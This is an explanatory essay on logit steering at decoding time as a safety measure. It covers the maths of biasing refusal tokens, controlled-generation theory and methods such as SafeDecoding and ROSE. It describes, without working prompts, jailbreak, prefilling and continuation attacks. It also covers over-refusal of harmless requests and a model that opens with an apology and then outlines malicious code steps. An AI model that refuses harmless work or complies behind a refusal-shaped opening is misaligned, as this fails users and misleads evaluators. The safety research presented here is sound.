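# What decoding-time logit steering can and cannot achieve as a safety mechanism

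## What is logit steering, and how is it used for safety?

Logit steering controls a language model's output by changing the scores the model gives to possible next words as it writes. It does not change the model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine its behaviour. Developers who use it for safety usually want the model to refuse harmful requests. If someone asks how to make a weapon, steering raises the probability of words that open a refusal, such as "Sorry" or "I cannot".

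Logit steering is a form of controlled generation, which means giving a model's text a chosen property while otherwise keeping it close to what the model would have written. Typical properties include reading level, politeness and toxicity, all of which *Steering Language Models Before They Speak* (An, Park and colleagues, 2026) covers. Harmlessness is another, and *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues, 2026) describes a growing line of work that pursues it while the model generates text.

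### How a model picks the next token

A language model takes text as input and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. English tokens match words fairly closely, but *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) includes a twelve-word German sentence that splits into 27 tokens. The software appends the chosen token to the text, and the model computes new probabilities from the longer text. This loop runs until the model produces an end marker or reaches a length limit. Each token the model generates therefore becomes part of the input for every later token.

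The probabilities come from raw scores called logits, one for each token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities by raising the number e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and dividing by the total:

p(v) = exp(z(v)) / Σ exp(z(u))

Here z(v) is the logit of token v, and the sum runs over all tokens u. The textbook's chapter *Large Language Models* gives a toy example with a vocabulary of four words that might follow "So long and thanks for". The logits are 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that", and softmax converts them to probabilities of 44%, 33%, 15% and 8%.

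The software then uses these probabilities to choose a token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable one, here "all", so the same input always gives the same text. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so "the" comes up about a third of the time. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is by dividing every logit by a number τ before the softmax. At τ = 0.5 the probability of "all" rises to 59%, and at τ = 0.1 it reaches 95%, which is nearly greedy. At τ = 10 the four words are almost equally likely. Because sampling is random, a model that refuses a harmful request on one try may answer it on the next.

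### What adding to a logit does

The simplest kind of steering adds a constant b to the logit of one token. In the softmax this multiplies that token's term by e^b and leaves all the other terms alone. The token's odds against everything else, p/(1 − p), therefore grow by a factor of exactly e^b, and its new probability is

p′ = e^b · p / (1 − p + e^b · p)

Suppose "Sorry" has a 5% chance of being the first word of an answer, and "Sure" has an 80% chance. The odds of "Sorry" are 1 to 19. Adding b = 3 to its logit multiplies those odds by about 20, which raises its probability to about 51%. The probabilities of all other tokens shrink in the same proportion, so "Sure" falls to about 41%. A greedy decoder would now open with "Sorry". With b = 2.5, it would still open with "Sure", but a sampler would pick "Sorry" 39% of the time.

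The starting probability matters as much as the size of the push:

| Probability before steering | b = 1 | b = 3 | b = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.03% | 0.2% | 1.5% |
| 1% | 2.7% | 17% | 60% |
| 5% | 13% | 51% | 89% |
| 20% | 40% | 83% | 97% |

A moderate bias can promote a refusal that is already a plausible opening, but it does little for one with a very low probability. Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) found in *SafeDecoding* that "Sorry" was still among a model's top candidates when an attack had made "Sure" dominant, so a moderate bias may be enough to promote it. For the same reason, such a bias is unlikely to make the model refuse ordinary questions. If a refusal has a 0.01% chance of opening the answer to a question about soup, a bias of 3 raises that chance to only about 0.2%.

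Users can steer logits without access to a model's internals if the company that runs the model offers the setting. OpenAI's logit_bias parameter accepts values from −100 to 100 and adds them to the logits before sampling. Values around −1 or 1 make a token somewhat less or more likely, while values near −100 or 100 ban or force it. Targeting a word can be difficult because a capital letter or a leading space can change how it splits into tokens, and a bias on part of a word can affect other words that contain the same token. The bias also applies at every position. In an example that encourages the word "microwave", OpenAI advises using a smaller value if the model keeps repeating it.

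A permanent bias towards "Sorry" would cause the same trouble, so safety methods often limit the adjustment to a steering window, a set of token positions such as the first two. Instead of adding a fixed amount, some methods use an expert model, a second model that developers have usually tuned for safety, and move the first model's probabilities towards the expert's. The steering strength is the number that sets how far they move. Some methods adjust the probabilities directly instead of the logits. Here, logit steering refers to both, since any change to one can be written as a change to the other.

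### Why refusals are an easy target

Promoting particular tokens works best when the desired behaviour starts with particular tokens, as refusals surprisingly often do. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) tested two small open models on 330 harmful instructions. Llama-2-7B-Chat began its answer with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of cases, and Gemma-7B-1.1-IT began with "I am unable" in 96.7%. Refusal tokens are tokens that typically begin a refusal, and an answer's opening is its first few tokens.

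Models learn to refuse in stock phrases because developers commonly fine-tune them on harmful requests paired with formulaic refusals. *Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026) found that most refusals in a widely used safety dataset consist of a boilerplate statement followed by a reason. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI long trained its models to either comply fully or refuse outright, and that an outright refusal was typically a single stock sentence of apology.

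However, the wording of refusals has changed over time. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), Li, Wang and colleagues sent 200 harmful prompts to each of 16 models. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, gave 144 refusals without any reason, and 72% of them were identical. Newer models varied their wording more and usually gave an ethical reason. OpenAI and Anthropic models from early 2024 apologised in more than 90% of their refusals, but by early 2026 the figure was between 0% and 4%. A list of refusal tokens built around "Sorry" would fit those newer models badly. It would also fail in other languages. *Steering Multimodal Large Language Models Decoding for Context-Aware Safety* (2025) acknowledges this limit for its own English list and proposes extracting refusal openings automatically from a sample of each model's refusals.

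For GPT-5, OpenAI switched to what Yuan and colleagues call safe-completions, a training approach that rewards safe and helpful output instead of a correct decision to refuse. When asked for the electrical details of igniting a firework compound, GPT-5 opens with "Sorry" and declines to give the numbers, then offers safety standards and a checklist for vendors. This answer is partly a refusal and partly help, and its first word gives little indication of how much of each it contains. Models can also refuse without a stock phrase such as "Sorry". Kim and Kim trained models only on the reasons for refusing, and these models turned down harmful requests by explaining that the act was illegal and dangerous.

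### Attacks and measurements

A jailbreak is a prompt designed to make a model answer a request it would normally refuse. Some jailbreaks use role-play or persuasion, and others append a string of odd-looking characters that an automated search has found to work. In a prefilling attack, the attacker writes the first tokens of the model's answer, such as "Sure, here's a detailed guide", and the model continues from there. This is easy with an open model because the attacker controls the software that runs it. A continuation attack gives the model an unfinished harmful text to continue.

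Researchers usually report the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer. The figure depends on who or what judges the answers. Qi and colleagues had GPT-4 decide whether each answer was harmful. A simpler method is to search each answer for stock refusal phrases and count the attack as successful if none appears. The phrase list in *SafeSteer* (2026) includes "I cannot" but also "illegal" and "not recommended", so a full set of instructions with a legal warning would count as a refusal. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) looks for such phrases only at the beginning of the answer. Both phrase checks are especially poor tests of refusal steering, because steering inserts the phrases they look for and can improve the score whatever the rest of the answer contains.

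Over-refusal is the opposite error, refusing a harmless request. Kim and Kim give the example of a model that declines to explain how to blow up a balloon. In their experiments, a Llama-3.1-8B model trained on refusals with the usual opening statement properly answered only 39% of the harmless but alarming-sounding questions in one test set, compared with 71% when it was trained only on the reasons for refusing. This change left compliance with harmful requests at 2% on one test set and raised it from 2% to 6% on another. Stock phrases make refusals easy to steer towards, but training on them also seems to tie refusal to surface features of a question.

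The last measure is KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler), which expresses how far one probability distribution has moved from another. For a steered distribution p′ and the original p it is

KL(p′ ‖ p) = Σ p′(v) · log( p′(v) / p(v) )

KL divergence is zero when the steered and original distributions are identical, and it grows as steering favours tokens that had low probability in the original model. In the worked example, where steering raised the probability of "Sorry" from 5% to 51%, it is about 0.87 using natural logarithms. For the soup question, where the same bias was applied to a refusal probability of 0.01%, it is about 0.004. Researchers use KL divergence to measure how much a safeguard changes the model's output distribution and to find where in an answer two models differ.

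### How steering differs from other safeguards

Retraining changes a model's weights, so its effects are present wherever the model runs, with no extra work when it generates text. But retraining needs data and computing time, and the result applies only to that model. Steering leaves the weights unchanged, so an operator can turn it on or off, or strengthen it, for a particular request. However, someone who downloads an open model can run it without the steering. The two approaches overlap in practice, because an expert model used for steering is itself trained.

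Activation steering intervenes earlier than logit steering. It adds a chosen direction to the model's hidden activations, the layers of intermediate numbers computed between the input text and the logits. *From Weights to Activations* (2026), a survey of this approach, reports that a small set of directions can control refusal across many prompts and languages. Activation steering can affect how the model represents the request, whereas logit steering acts only after the model has computed its scores. However, activation steering needs access to the model's internals, and An and colleagues note that it can damage fluency or reasoning. The distinction between the two approaches is not always sharp. For example, the method in *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (2026) alters the last hidden representation, from which the model directly computes its logits.

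A blocking classifier inspects the request or the answer and, if it finds a problem, stops the exchange or substitutes a fixed message. Unlike logit steering, it does not change how the model generates text. In the study by Li and colleagues, blocking occurred in 2% of cases, where the service returned an error instead of an answer from the model. A blocking classifier can withhold a whole answer regardless of how it begins, which logit steering at the opening cannot do. The two methods can be combined. *ConceptGuard* (2025) describes a detector that can either trigger a fixed refusal or bias the logits towards refusal tokens. The bias is meant to give finer control and help avoid over-refusal.

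### The opening and the whole answer

Steering acts on one token at a time, but whether an answer is safe depends on the whole answer. Steering a few tokens can affect the rest because each token becomes input for the next. For example, the likely continuations after "Sorry" differ from those after "Sure", even if steering stops after that first word. If this influence is strong enough, steering two tokens can determine whether a 300-token answer is safe.

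The odds rule does not guarantee that, because it fixes the probability of the steered token but not what follows. Li and colleagues illustrate their coding scheme with several replies, including one from Zephyr-7B-beta, a small open model, to a request for malicious code disguised as an ordinary app. The reply opens with an apology and a statement that the model cannot share such code, then continues with "However" and outlines the steps a malicious developer might take. This reply was not steered, but its opening is exactly what refusal steering is meant to produce.

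Qi and colleagues describe a similar problem in safety training. They call alignment shallow when training mainly changes the model's first few output tokens, and deep when the model can return to a refusal after harmful text has already begun. A prefilling attack tests for deep alignment because the attacker has already filled the positions where a refusal would normally start, and "Sorry" is an unlikely word in the middle of a helpful sentence. The central question for logit steering is similarly whether it changes the whole answer or only its opening.

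## What does the theory of controlled generation say a token-level push can guarantee?

In principle, the theory of controlled generation gives the size of bias that would make a whole answer safe, which the odds rule does not. It specifies an exact adjustment for every candidate token at every position, based on how the finished answer is likely to end. Practical methods can only estimate that adjustment, and a fixed bonus for refusal tokens is one of the cruder estimates.

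### The exact rule

Let x be the text so far, v a candidate for the next token, and a the property that the finished answer should have, such as being safe. There are two ways to compute the probability that v comes next and the finished answer has property a:

P(v | x) · P(a | x, v) = P(a | x) · P(v | x, a)

Dividing both sides by P(a | x) gives the probability of v among only those continuations that end with the property. Since P(a | x) is the same for every candidate, it only rescales the result:

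P(v | x, a) ∝ P(v | x) · P(a | x, v)

The first factor is the model's own prediction. The second is the probability that the finished answer will be safe if v comes next and the unsteered model writes the rest. The rule adds log P(a | x, v) to the logit of v, so exact conditioning is a form of logit steering with a bias that changes with the request and with every token. For a question about soup, almost every continuation is harmless, so this probability is close to 1 for all candidates and the logits barely change.

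Applying the rule at every step gives the right distribution over whole answers. When the steps are multiplied together, each forecast cancels against the denominator of the next step, which leaves

P(answer | a) = P(answer) · P(a | answer) / P(a)

If a judge can tell with certainty whether a finished answer is safe, conditioning the model on a safe verdict gives every unsafe answer probability zero and keeps the safe answers in their original proportions. *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation* (Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman, 2020) proves that, of all distributions that always satisfy the constraint, this one is closest to the original model in KL divergence. The divergence is −log P(a), where P(a) is the probability that the original model gives a safe answer. No method, whether steering or retraining, can make a model's answers always safe with a smaller divergence.

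### A worked example

Suppose a model opens its response to a harmful request with a refusal 20% of the time and with compliance 80% of the time. After a refusal opening, the finished answer is safe with probability 0.9. In the remaining cases, the model apologises and then gives the instructions anyway. After a compliant opening, the answer is safe with probability 0.3, perhaps because the model changes course or gives nothing usable. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) attributes this kind of dependence on the opening to autoregressive consistency, a model's tendency to continue text in the way it began.

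Without steering, the chance of a safe answer is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.42. If a bias on the first token raises the chance of a refusal opening to 95%, the chance of a safe answer rises to 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.3 = 0.87. A stronger bias can add little, because even a model that always opened with a refusal would give a safe answer only 90% of the time.

Exact conditioning makes every answer safe. It also changes the model less than the first-token push does, with a KL divergence of 0.87 nats compared with 1.34.

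| Method | Refusal openings | Safe answers | KL divergence | Safe answers if the opening is forced to comply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 20% | 42% | 0 | 30% |
| First-token push | 81% | 79% | 0.87 | 30% |
| Stronger first-token push | 95% | 87% | 1.34 | 30% |
| Exact conditioning at every step | 43% | 100% | 0.87 | 100% |

Under exact conditioning, the model still opens with compliance more often than with refusal. A refusal opening is three times as likely to end safely as a compliant one, so exact conditioning adds log 3, or about 1.1, to the refusal logit. Making 95% of answers open with a refusal would take a bias of about 4.3. Exact conditioning can use the smaller bias because it also acts on later tokens, steering answers that began with "Sure" towards a harmless ending. Only 0.13 of the 0.87 nats of change occur at the opening. If an operator applied exact conditioning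 to the first token and then switched it off, only 56% of answers would be safe.

The last column shows a prefilling attack, in which the attacker has already fixed the first token. Pushing on that token therefore has no effect, and the probability of a safe answer stays at 30%. Exact conditioning can still make the answer safe, but it has to shift the distribution over the rest of the answer by 1.2 nats.

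These results depend on the numbers chosen. If 99.9% of answers that opened with a refusal were safe, a strong push on the first token would be nearly enough whenever the model wrote its own opening. But whatever the numbers, steering only the opening cannot make answers safer on average than they are after the safest available opening.

### Estimating how the answer will end

The difficulty is the second factor. To compute it exactly, a program would have to list every possible continuation, judge each one, and add up the results weighted by their probabilities:

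P(a | x, v) = Σ P(a | x, v, rest) · P(rest | x, v)

*TRACE Back from the Future* (Weng, Wang and Van den Broeck, 2025) points out that the number of terms in the sum over possible continuations grows exponentially with the length of the text. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^47 possible ten-token continuations. Controlled-generation methods differ mainly in what they use in place of this sum.

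*FUDGE* (Yang and Klein, 2021) trains a classifier to predict from an unfinished text whether the finished text will have a desired attribute, such as formality. Each labeled training text is cut off at every possible point, and each piece keeps the full text's label, so the first two words of a formal sentence are still labeled "formal". At each generation step, FUDGE takes the 200 most likely next tokens, multiplies the language model's probability for each by the classifier's prediction, and rescales the results so they sum to 1.

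Because the classifier predicts whether the finished text will have the desired property, it can favour a word that only helps later. In one test, GPT-2 Medium had to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "fear". Writing "clear" after seven syllables would have left the line short of the required ten, so the model wrote "pretty clear". FUDGE met the requirements for metre, rhyme and sentence ending in 44% of couplets, compared with 21% for a fine-tuned model and none for the original model. Shakespeare's own lines scored only 45%, which suggests that the checker is strict. Yang and Klein say that FUDGE cannot guarantee the property, because the classifier is approximate and the method considers only 200 candidate tokens at each step.

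A classifier of this kind normally has to run once for every candidate token. Krause, Gotmare and colleagues (2020), in *GeDi*, avoid this with a small language model that can write in two modes, for example toxic and non-toxic. If both classes are equally common, Bayes' rule turns its two sets of predictions into a class probability:

P(a | x, v) = P(x, v | a) / [P(x, v | a) + P(x, v | not a)]

Two runs of the small model are then enough to score every token in the vocabulary. However, the forecast applies to texts like those in the small model's training data, which may differ from what the large model would write next. Krause and colleagues also raise the class probability to a power greater than 1 to strengthen control, a step they call a heuristic. Yang and Klein don't use a similar multiplier because it departs from the exact rule.

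DExperts uses two additional models and no explicit forecast. Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, fine-tuned an expert on text with the desired property and an "anti-expert" on text without it. If z, z⁺ and z⁻ are the logits of the original model, the expert and the anti-expert, the steered distribution is

P′ = softmax(z + α(z⁺ − z⁻))

which is the same as

P′(v | x) ∝ P(v | x) · [P⁺(v | x) / P⁻(v | x)]^α

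The steering strength is α. A token gains probability if the expert assigns it a higher probability than the anti-expert does. After "When she rejected his advance, he grabbed", a toxic anti-expert gives "her" a higher probability than "his", so subtracting its logits makes "his" more likely relative to "her".

The DExperts formula resembles the exact rule but does not reproduce it, even with a perfect expert and anti-expert. By Bayes' rule, the ratio P⁺/P⁻ measures how much a token changes the odds of a safe ending, whereas the exact rule uses the probability of a safe ending. In the worked example, that probability is 3 times as high after a refusal as after compliance, but the odds are 21 times as high (9 to 1 compared with 3 to 7). With α = 1, DExperts would therefore open with a refusal 84% of the time, compared with 43% under the exact rule. No setting of α is correct for every request,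 so developers have to choose it by experiment.

Liu and colleagues chose α = 2 after comparing toxicity with fluency. They had GPT-2 Large write 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for each of 10,000 harmless prompts. Steering reduced the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation from 52% to 13%. The share fell from 52% to 11% when they steered a GPT-3 model using only the 100 token probabilities that OpenAI's service disclosed. So the formula can work well without access to a model's internals, though more than one prompt in ten still led to a toxic continuation.

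### Values in place of probabilities

Safety is often a matter of degree, and a reward model may score answers instead of sorting them into safe and unsafe. Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, train a "prefix scorer" to predict the final reward from an unfinished answer. Its target is the value function V(x, v), the average reward if v comes next and the original model writes the rest. The steered distribution is

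P′(v | x) ∝ P(v | x) · exp(λ · V(x, v))

with λ as the steering strength. One way to train the scorer is FUDGE's: have the original model finish many answers and attach the final reward to every partial version. The other, CD-Q, relies on the fact that the value of a partial answer equals the average value of its possible one-token extensions.

Mudgal and colleagues prove that this formula gives the best trade-off between reward and KL divergence, one token at a time. They note that the token-by-token problem is more restrictive than the usual one, which weighs the reward of a whole answer against the change to the whole answer. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Q♯*, show that the formula does not solve the whole-answer problem in general. The correct bias there is

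log E[exp(λ · reward)]

where E is the average over the original model's ways of finishing the answer. Averaging before or after taking the exponential makes a large difference when steering is strong.

In the worked example, let a safe answer earn a reward of 1 and an unsafe one 0, and set λ = 10. The average reward is then 0.9 after a refusal opening and 0.3 after a compliant one. The formula of Mudgal and colleagues therefore gives refusals an advantage of 10 × 0.6 = 6 in the logits, and 99% of answers open with one. The corrected formula gives an advantage of about 1.1, and 43% of answers open with a refusal, the same share as under exact conditioning. The corrected advantage is smaller because later steering can still make an answer safe after a compliant opening. The plain average ignores this and values each opening as if steering were about to stop.

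A fixed bonus on refusal tokens is much simpler than any of these methods. Within the steering window, it replaces log P(a | x, v) with a constant b for listed tokens and zero for all others. Outside the window, the bonus is zero for every token. This replaces a forecast of the ending with a guess based on wording. The guess would be exact if choosing any listed token made a safe ending e^b times as likely as choosing any unlisted one. That factor is 3 in the worked example and close to 1 for the soup question, so one value of b cannot suit both. SafeDecoding takes its adjustment from an expert model instead of a list, but Wang, Zhu and Cheng (2025) note in *Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding* that it does so only for the first few tokens.

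### What the guarantee assumes

The 100% in the worked example requires a judge that never passes a harmful answer. If the judge instead passes 5% of harmful answers and all safe ones, conditioning exactly on its approval gives 0.42 / (0.42 + 0.58 × 0.05), or about 94% safe answers. If a jailbreak has reduced the model's own rate of safe answers to 1%, the same judge and calculation give only 17%, because when safe answers are this rare, most of the answers the judge passes are harmful.

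Formal proofs of safety also depend on how harm is measured. In *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time*, Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) track a "safety state" through the whole answer and show that answers are safe with probability approaching one, provided the method solves the resulting optimisation problem. Such a proof covers harm only as the safety constraint measures it.

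A separate problem is that errors in the forecast can build up over a long answer. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this with a model that writes the letters a, b and c at random and must avoid c. An exact forecast makes a and b equally likely. If the forecast is 10% too high after every a, the sampler picks a about 52% of the time. That hardly matters for one letter, but over 10,000 letters the excess is so consistent that the distribution of steered texts barely overlaps with the intended one. The error doesn't break the rule in this case, because the texts still never contain c.

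Their second example is more worrying for safety. The forecast is correct but one token late, so it scores only the text so far, not the candidates for the next token. Every candidate therefore gets the same bonus, which cancels in the softmax, and steering has no effect. A harm detector that recognises a dangerous instruction only after the model has written it would fail in the same way. Rohatgi and colleagues propose letting the sampler erase tokens and try again, so that a late warning is still useful.

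Weng and colleagues instead simplify the model whose future they forecast. Their method, TRACE, trains a hidden Markov model, a much simpler kind of sequence model, to imitate the language model, and scores text by multiplying a weight for each token. These two simplifications let a program compute the sum over all continuations exactly, and generation takes about 1.1 times as long as usual. On GPT-2 Large, the share of prompts that produced any toxic continuation fell from 25% to under 3%. This result is hard to compare with the 13% reported for DExperts, which comes from the earlier study, where unsteered GPT-2 scored 52%. Toxicity also suits word-by-word scoring unusually well, whereas instructions for making a weapon may consist entirely of ordinary words.

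### Correcting tokens or reweighting answers

Some properties are easy to check as the model writes. A program that needs valid code or data can set the probability of every forbidden token to zero at each step, a technique called locally constrained decoding. Loula, LeBrun and colleagues (2025), in *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo*, explain that this differs from conditioning on the whole text because it rescales the surviving probabilities at every step. As a result, a path whose later continuations are almost all forbidden is as likely to be chosen as one that loses none.

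*Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling* (2025) illustrates the difference with two-letter strings, of which only "aa" and "ba" are allowed. The model starts with "a" 90% of the time, usually continuing to the forbidden "ab". Suppose it follows "a" with "b" 99% of the time and always follows "b" with "a". Local decoding permits "a" as the first letter because "aa" is still possible, then forces the second letter to be "a", so it produces "aa" 90% of the time. Without local decoding, "ba" would make up 92% of the allowed strings the model produced.

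Enforcing a rule one token at a time can produce text that obeys the rule at every step but never reaches a sensible ending. *Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs* (2023) gives the example of continuing "The Fed says" without using any word longer than five letters. Local masking produces "the cost of a 30-yr fixed mortg", which has no good continuation. *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (Dang, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes a decoder that keeps opening brackets, each one valid, until it reaches its length limit with none of them closed. Blocking dangerous words one at a time could similarly leave a model complying with a harmful request, but in different words.

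Rejection sampling instead judges whole answers, and the model keeps writing new ones until one passes. This method samples exactly from the conditioned distribution and needs no forecast. It takes 1/P(a) attempts on average, which is 2.4 in the worked example but 100 if only 1% of answers are safe.

Sequential Monte Carlo is designed to reach the same distribution with less waste. The program writes many answers, called particles, in parallel. After each step it forecasts how promising each partial answer is and weights it accordingly, then copies those with high weights and drops those with low ones. At the end it reweights the finished answers using the judge's verdict and divides out the influence of the earlier forecasts.

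Of 100 particles in the worked example, about 20 open with a refusal and 80 with compliance. Weighting them by their forecast probabilities of a safe answer, 0.9 and 0.3, and resampling gives about 43 and 57. When the answers are complete, 39 of the first group and 17 of the second are safe. Dividing each safe answer's weight by its original forecast restores the 43-to-57 mix that exact conditioning requires. Without the forecast, 18 and 24 safe answers would have survived, in the same proportion. A better forecast therefore leaves more usable answers, and the final weights correct their mix.

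*Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (Zhao, Brekelmans et al., 2024) calls these forecasts "twist functions" and shows that the best possible one is the expected score of the finished text, which is the second factor in the exact rule. The paper also uses the method to find undesirable outputs for testing, since it works equally well when the target property is "toxic". *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) faces the same obstacle when combining several models and also guides the search with a computable substitute.

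The correction is exact only as the number of particles grows without limit. With a finite number, every particle may be harmful, and reweighting cannot then produce a safe answer. Dang and colleagues note that the speed of convergence depends on how well the program proposes new tokens. Loula and colleagues found that sequential Monte Carlo outperformed methods that check only finished texts, while using five to ten times fewer particles. Their tasks were writing code and database queries, inferring goals and designing molecules, where a program can check partial results more reliably than it can check for harm.

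Whole-answer methods also delay the reply, because the user sees nothing until the program has compared the finished versions. Mudgal and colleagues instead generate several versions of the next block of tokens, keep the one with the highest predicted reward, and continue from there. This shortens the delay to one block, but the choice again depends on a prediction.

*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) uses a single safety penalty both to choose among complete answers and to guide individual tokens. It calibrates the penalty on a small set of examples to keep average harm within a chosen limit. When a scorer picks the best of several complete answers, the calibrated penalty corresponds to the solution of the optimization problem constrained by that limit, but guiding individual tokens with the same penalty is a heuristic without an exact guarantee. The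 whole-answer version also gave the best balance of helpfulness and harmlessness among the steering methods tested. Its guarantee covers only average harm across answers, so a particular answer can still be harmful.

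## How do the main refusal-steering methods work?

Refusal-steering methods replace the forecast in the exact rule with something that takes less compute, such as a list of words, a second prompt, a second model or a test of the request. Some stop steering after a token or two, while others adjust every token of the answer.

### A fixed bonus on listed tokens

The simplest method adds a fixed bonus to the logits of a few refusal tokens at the start of the answer. It needs no second model and almost no extra computation. The operator only has to choose the tokens and the size of the bonus, but neither choice is easy.

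The list of tokens to boost is a problem because many refusals ("I cannot") and some helpful answers ("I can show you how") both begin with "I". A bonus on "I" makes both more likely, but leaving it off the list misses one of the most common refusal openings.

Using the same bonus for every request is a problem. *Sparse Evidence, Decoupled Decisions* (2026), a paper on models that answer questions about video, proves that a constant bonus cannot make a model better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Each request has a margin, which measures how strongly the model favours a refusal opening. Adding a constant to the refusal logits raises every margin equally, so the ranking of requests does not change. Among the paper's 80 training examples, the lowest margin for a harmful request was −9.44, and the highest for a harmless one was −7.56. Any bonus large enough to raise the harmful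 request to zero would put the harmless one at 1.88 or more. Its method therefore retrains the weights that produce the first token.

Customers can add a fixed bonus to the logits of chosen tokens through settings such as OpenAI's logit_bias, but they may lose that access because the setting can leak information about the model. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) describes an attack that relies on the setting and suggests removing it or replacing it with a list of banned tokens. A ban list would let customers block "Sure" but not promote "Sorry".

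*Refusal Tokens* (2024) adds a special token to the model for controlling refusals, which avoids the problem of ambiguous words. This requires changing the model. It also creates a new vulnerability, because a user who could insert the matching "respond" token at the start of an answer could switch the refusal off. The paper therefore advises providers not to give users access to that token.

### Contrasting two prompts

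A model's behaviour depends on its system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before the user's request. Running the same model with two different system prompts can therefore show which tokens are associated with harmful answers. Zhong, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *ROSE Doesn't Do That*, pair an ordinary prompt asking for safe answers with a "reverse" prompt asking for harmful ones. At each step the model computes logits with both prompts, and ROSE combines them as

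z = z_safe − α · z_reverse

The software then appends the chosen token to both inputs and repeats the process until the answer ends. The steering window is the whole answer, and every token takes two runs of the model.

Suppose "Sure" and "Sorry" are the only two candidate tokens. The model gives "Sure" 65% and "Sorry" 35% with the safe prompt, and 99% and 1% with the reverse prompt. At α = 0.5, the value Zhong and colleagues use for generating text, ROSE divides each token's probability under the safe prompt by the square root of its probability under the reverse prompt. After rescaling to sum to 100%, "Sorry" rises to 84%, mainly because it was so unlikely under the reverse prompt.

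ROSE's formula is close to that of DExperts, but it flattens the probability distribution when its two prompts lead to the same predictions, as they might halfway through a soup recipe. The formula then multiplies every logit by 1 − α, which is the same as raising the temperature to 1/(1 − α), or 2 at α = 0.5. Three candidates with probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1% would end up at 70%, 22% and 7%. DExperts avoids this because the expert's and anti-expert's logits cancel when they are the same, leaving the original model's logits unchanged.

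This effect doesn't show up under greedy decoding, which Zhong and colleagues used, because the order of the candidates doesn't change below α = 1. A sampler would choose unlikely words more often. At α = 1 all the candidates would be equally likely, and above 1 their order would reverse. That fits the fall in performance Zhong and colleagues found at α = 1.1, which they attribute to the logits of normal tokens being severely disturbed.

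The reverse prompt does not always have to describe harmful behaviour. On CValues, a safety test scored by accuracy, a hand-written reverse prompt raised the score of Alpaca-7B, a small open model, from 68.8% to 72.5%. A nonsense prompt about a pineapple-scented juggler raised it to 71.7%, and leaving out the second system prompt raised it to 71.4%. Much of the gain on this test therefore came from contrasting the safe prompt with almost anything else. On another test, SafetyBench, the hand-written prompt gave a small improvement and the nonsense prompt gave none. Zhong and colleagues also found that the reverse prompts that did the most damage when used alone produced the largest gains when subtracted.

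*Safety Alignment of Large Language Models via Contrasting Safe and Harmful Distributions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) builds on this by training the two prompts instead of writing them. Its method, Adversarial Contrastive Decoding, uses soft prompts, which are sequences of vectors that the model receives in place of words. Training begins with 100 safe and 100 unsafe instructions written by ChatGPT. An uncensored model answers each instruction under three prompts, which gives 600 instruction–answer pairs.

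Training the safeguarding prompt makes the model more likely to refuse the unsafe instructions and less likely to give harmful answers, while training the adversarial prompt does the reverse. Both prompts must also preserve normal answers to the safe instructions, so that the contrast between them mainly concerns harm. The training takes a few minutes of computing per model and leaves the model's weights unchanged. The method then subtracts one set of logits from the other at every token, as ROSE does, with a recommended α of 0.4 or 0.5.

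Subtracting the adversarial prompt does little unless the other prompt already favours refusal. Zhang and colleagues tested different pairs on an uncensored version of Llama-2-7B, using harmful requests from a collection called AdvBench:

| Prompt that supplies the main logits | Prompt whose logits are subtracted | Harmless answers |
|---|---|---|
| Trained safeguarding prompt | Trained adversarial prompt | 96% |
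| Trained safeguarding prompt | No prompt | 92% |
| Hand-written safe prompt | Trained adversarial prompt | 82% |
| No prompt | Trained adversarial prompt | 18% |

In the last row, the model tends to comply on both sides of the subtraction, so there is little difference to amplify. The safeguarding prompt matters more on this test than the adversarial prompt, which adds only four percentage points. The adversarial prompt has a larger effect on HarmfulQA, another set of harmful questions, where it raises the share of harmless answers from 68% to 95%.

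### SafeDecoding

SafeDecoding steers the original model using an expert model, a copy trained further to refuse. Xu and colleagues start with 36 harmful queries from 18 categories, including fraud, weapons and animal abuse. The original model answers each query twice, and GPT-4 keeps only the answers that explicitly refuse, which leaves at most 72 examples. Fine-tuning on them takes less than a minute with LoRA, a technique that trains a small set of added weights.

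Training the expert on the original model's own refusals keeps the two models' wording close. Xu and colleagues avoided public safety datasets because training on them can change the first few tokens so much that the two models no longer share sensible candidates. But their approach requires an original model that can refuse, so for Dolphin, an uncensored model, they had to write a system prompt telling it to reject requests. Zhang and colleagues got weaker results from SafeDecoding on uncensored models, and they think an expert made from such a model is not safe enough to provide a strong contrast.

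When a user sends a request, the original model and the expert each rank the possible next tokens. SafeDecoding takes the top k tokens from each ranking and keeps those that appear in both. It uses the smallest k that leaves at least c shared tokens, with c = 5 by default. This prevents the expert from introducing a token that the original model ranks very low. SafeDecoding therefore also cannot choose a refusal token outside the shared set, however high the expert ranks it.

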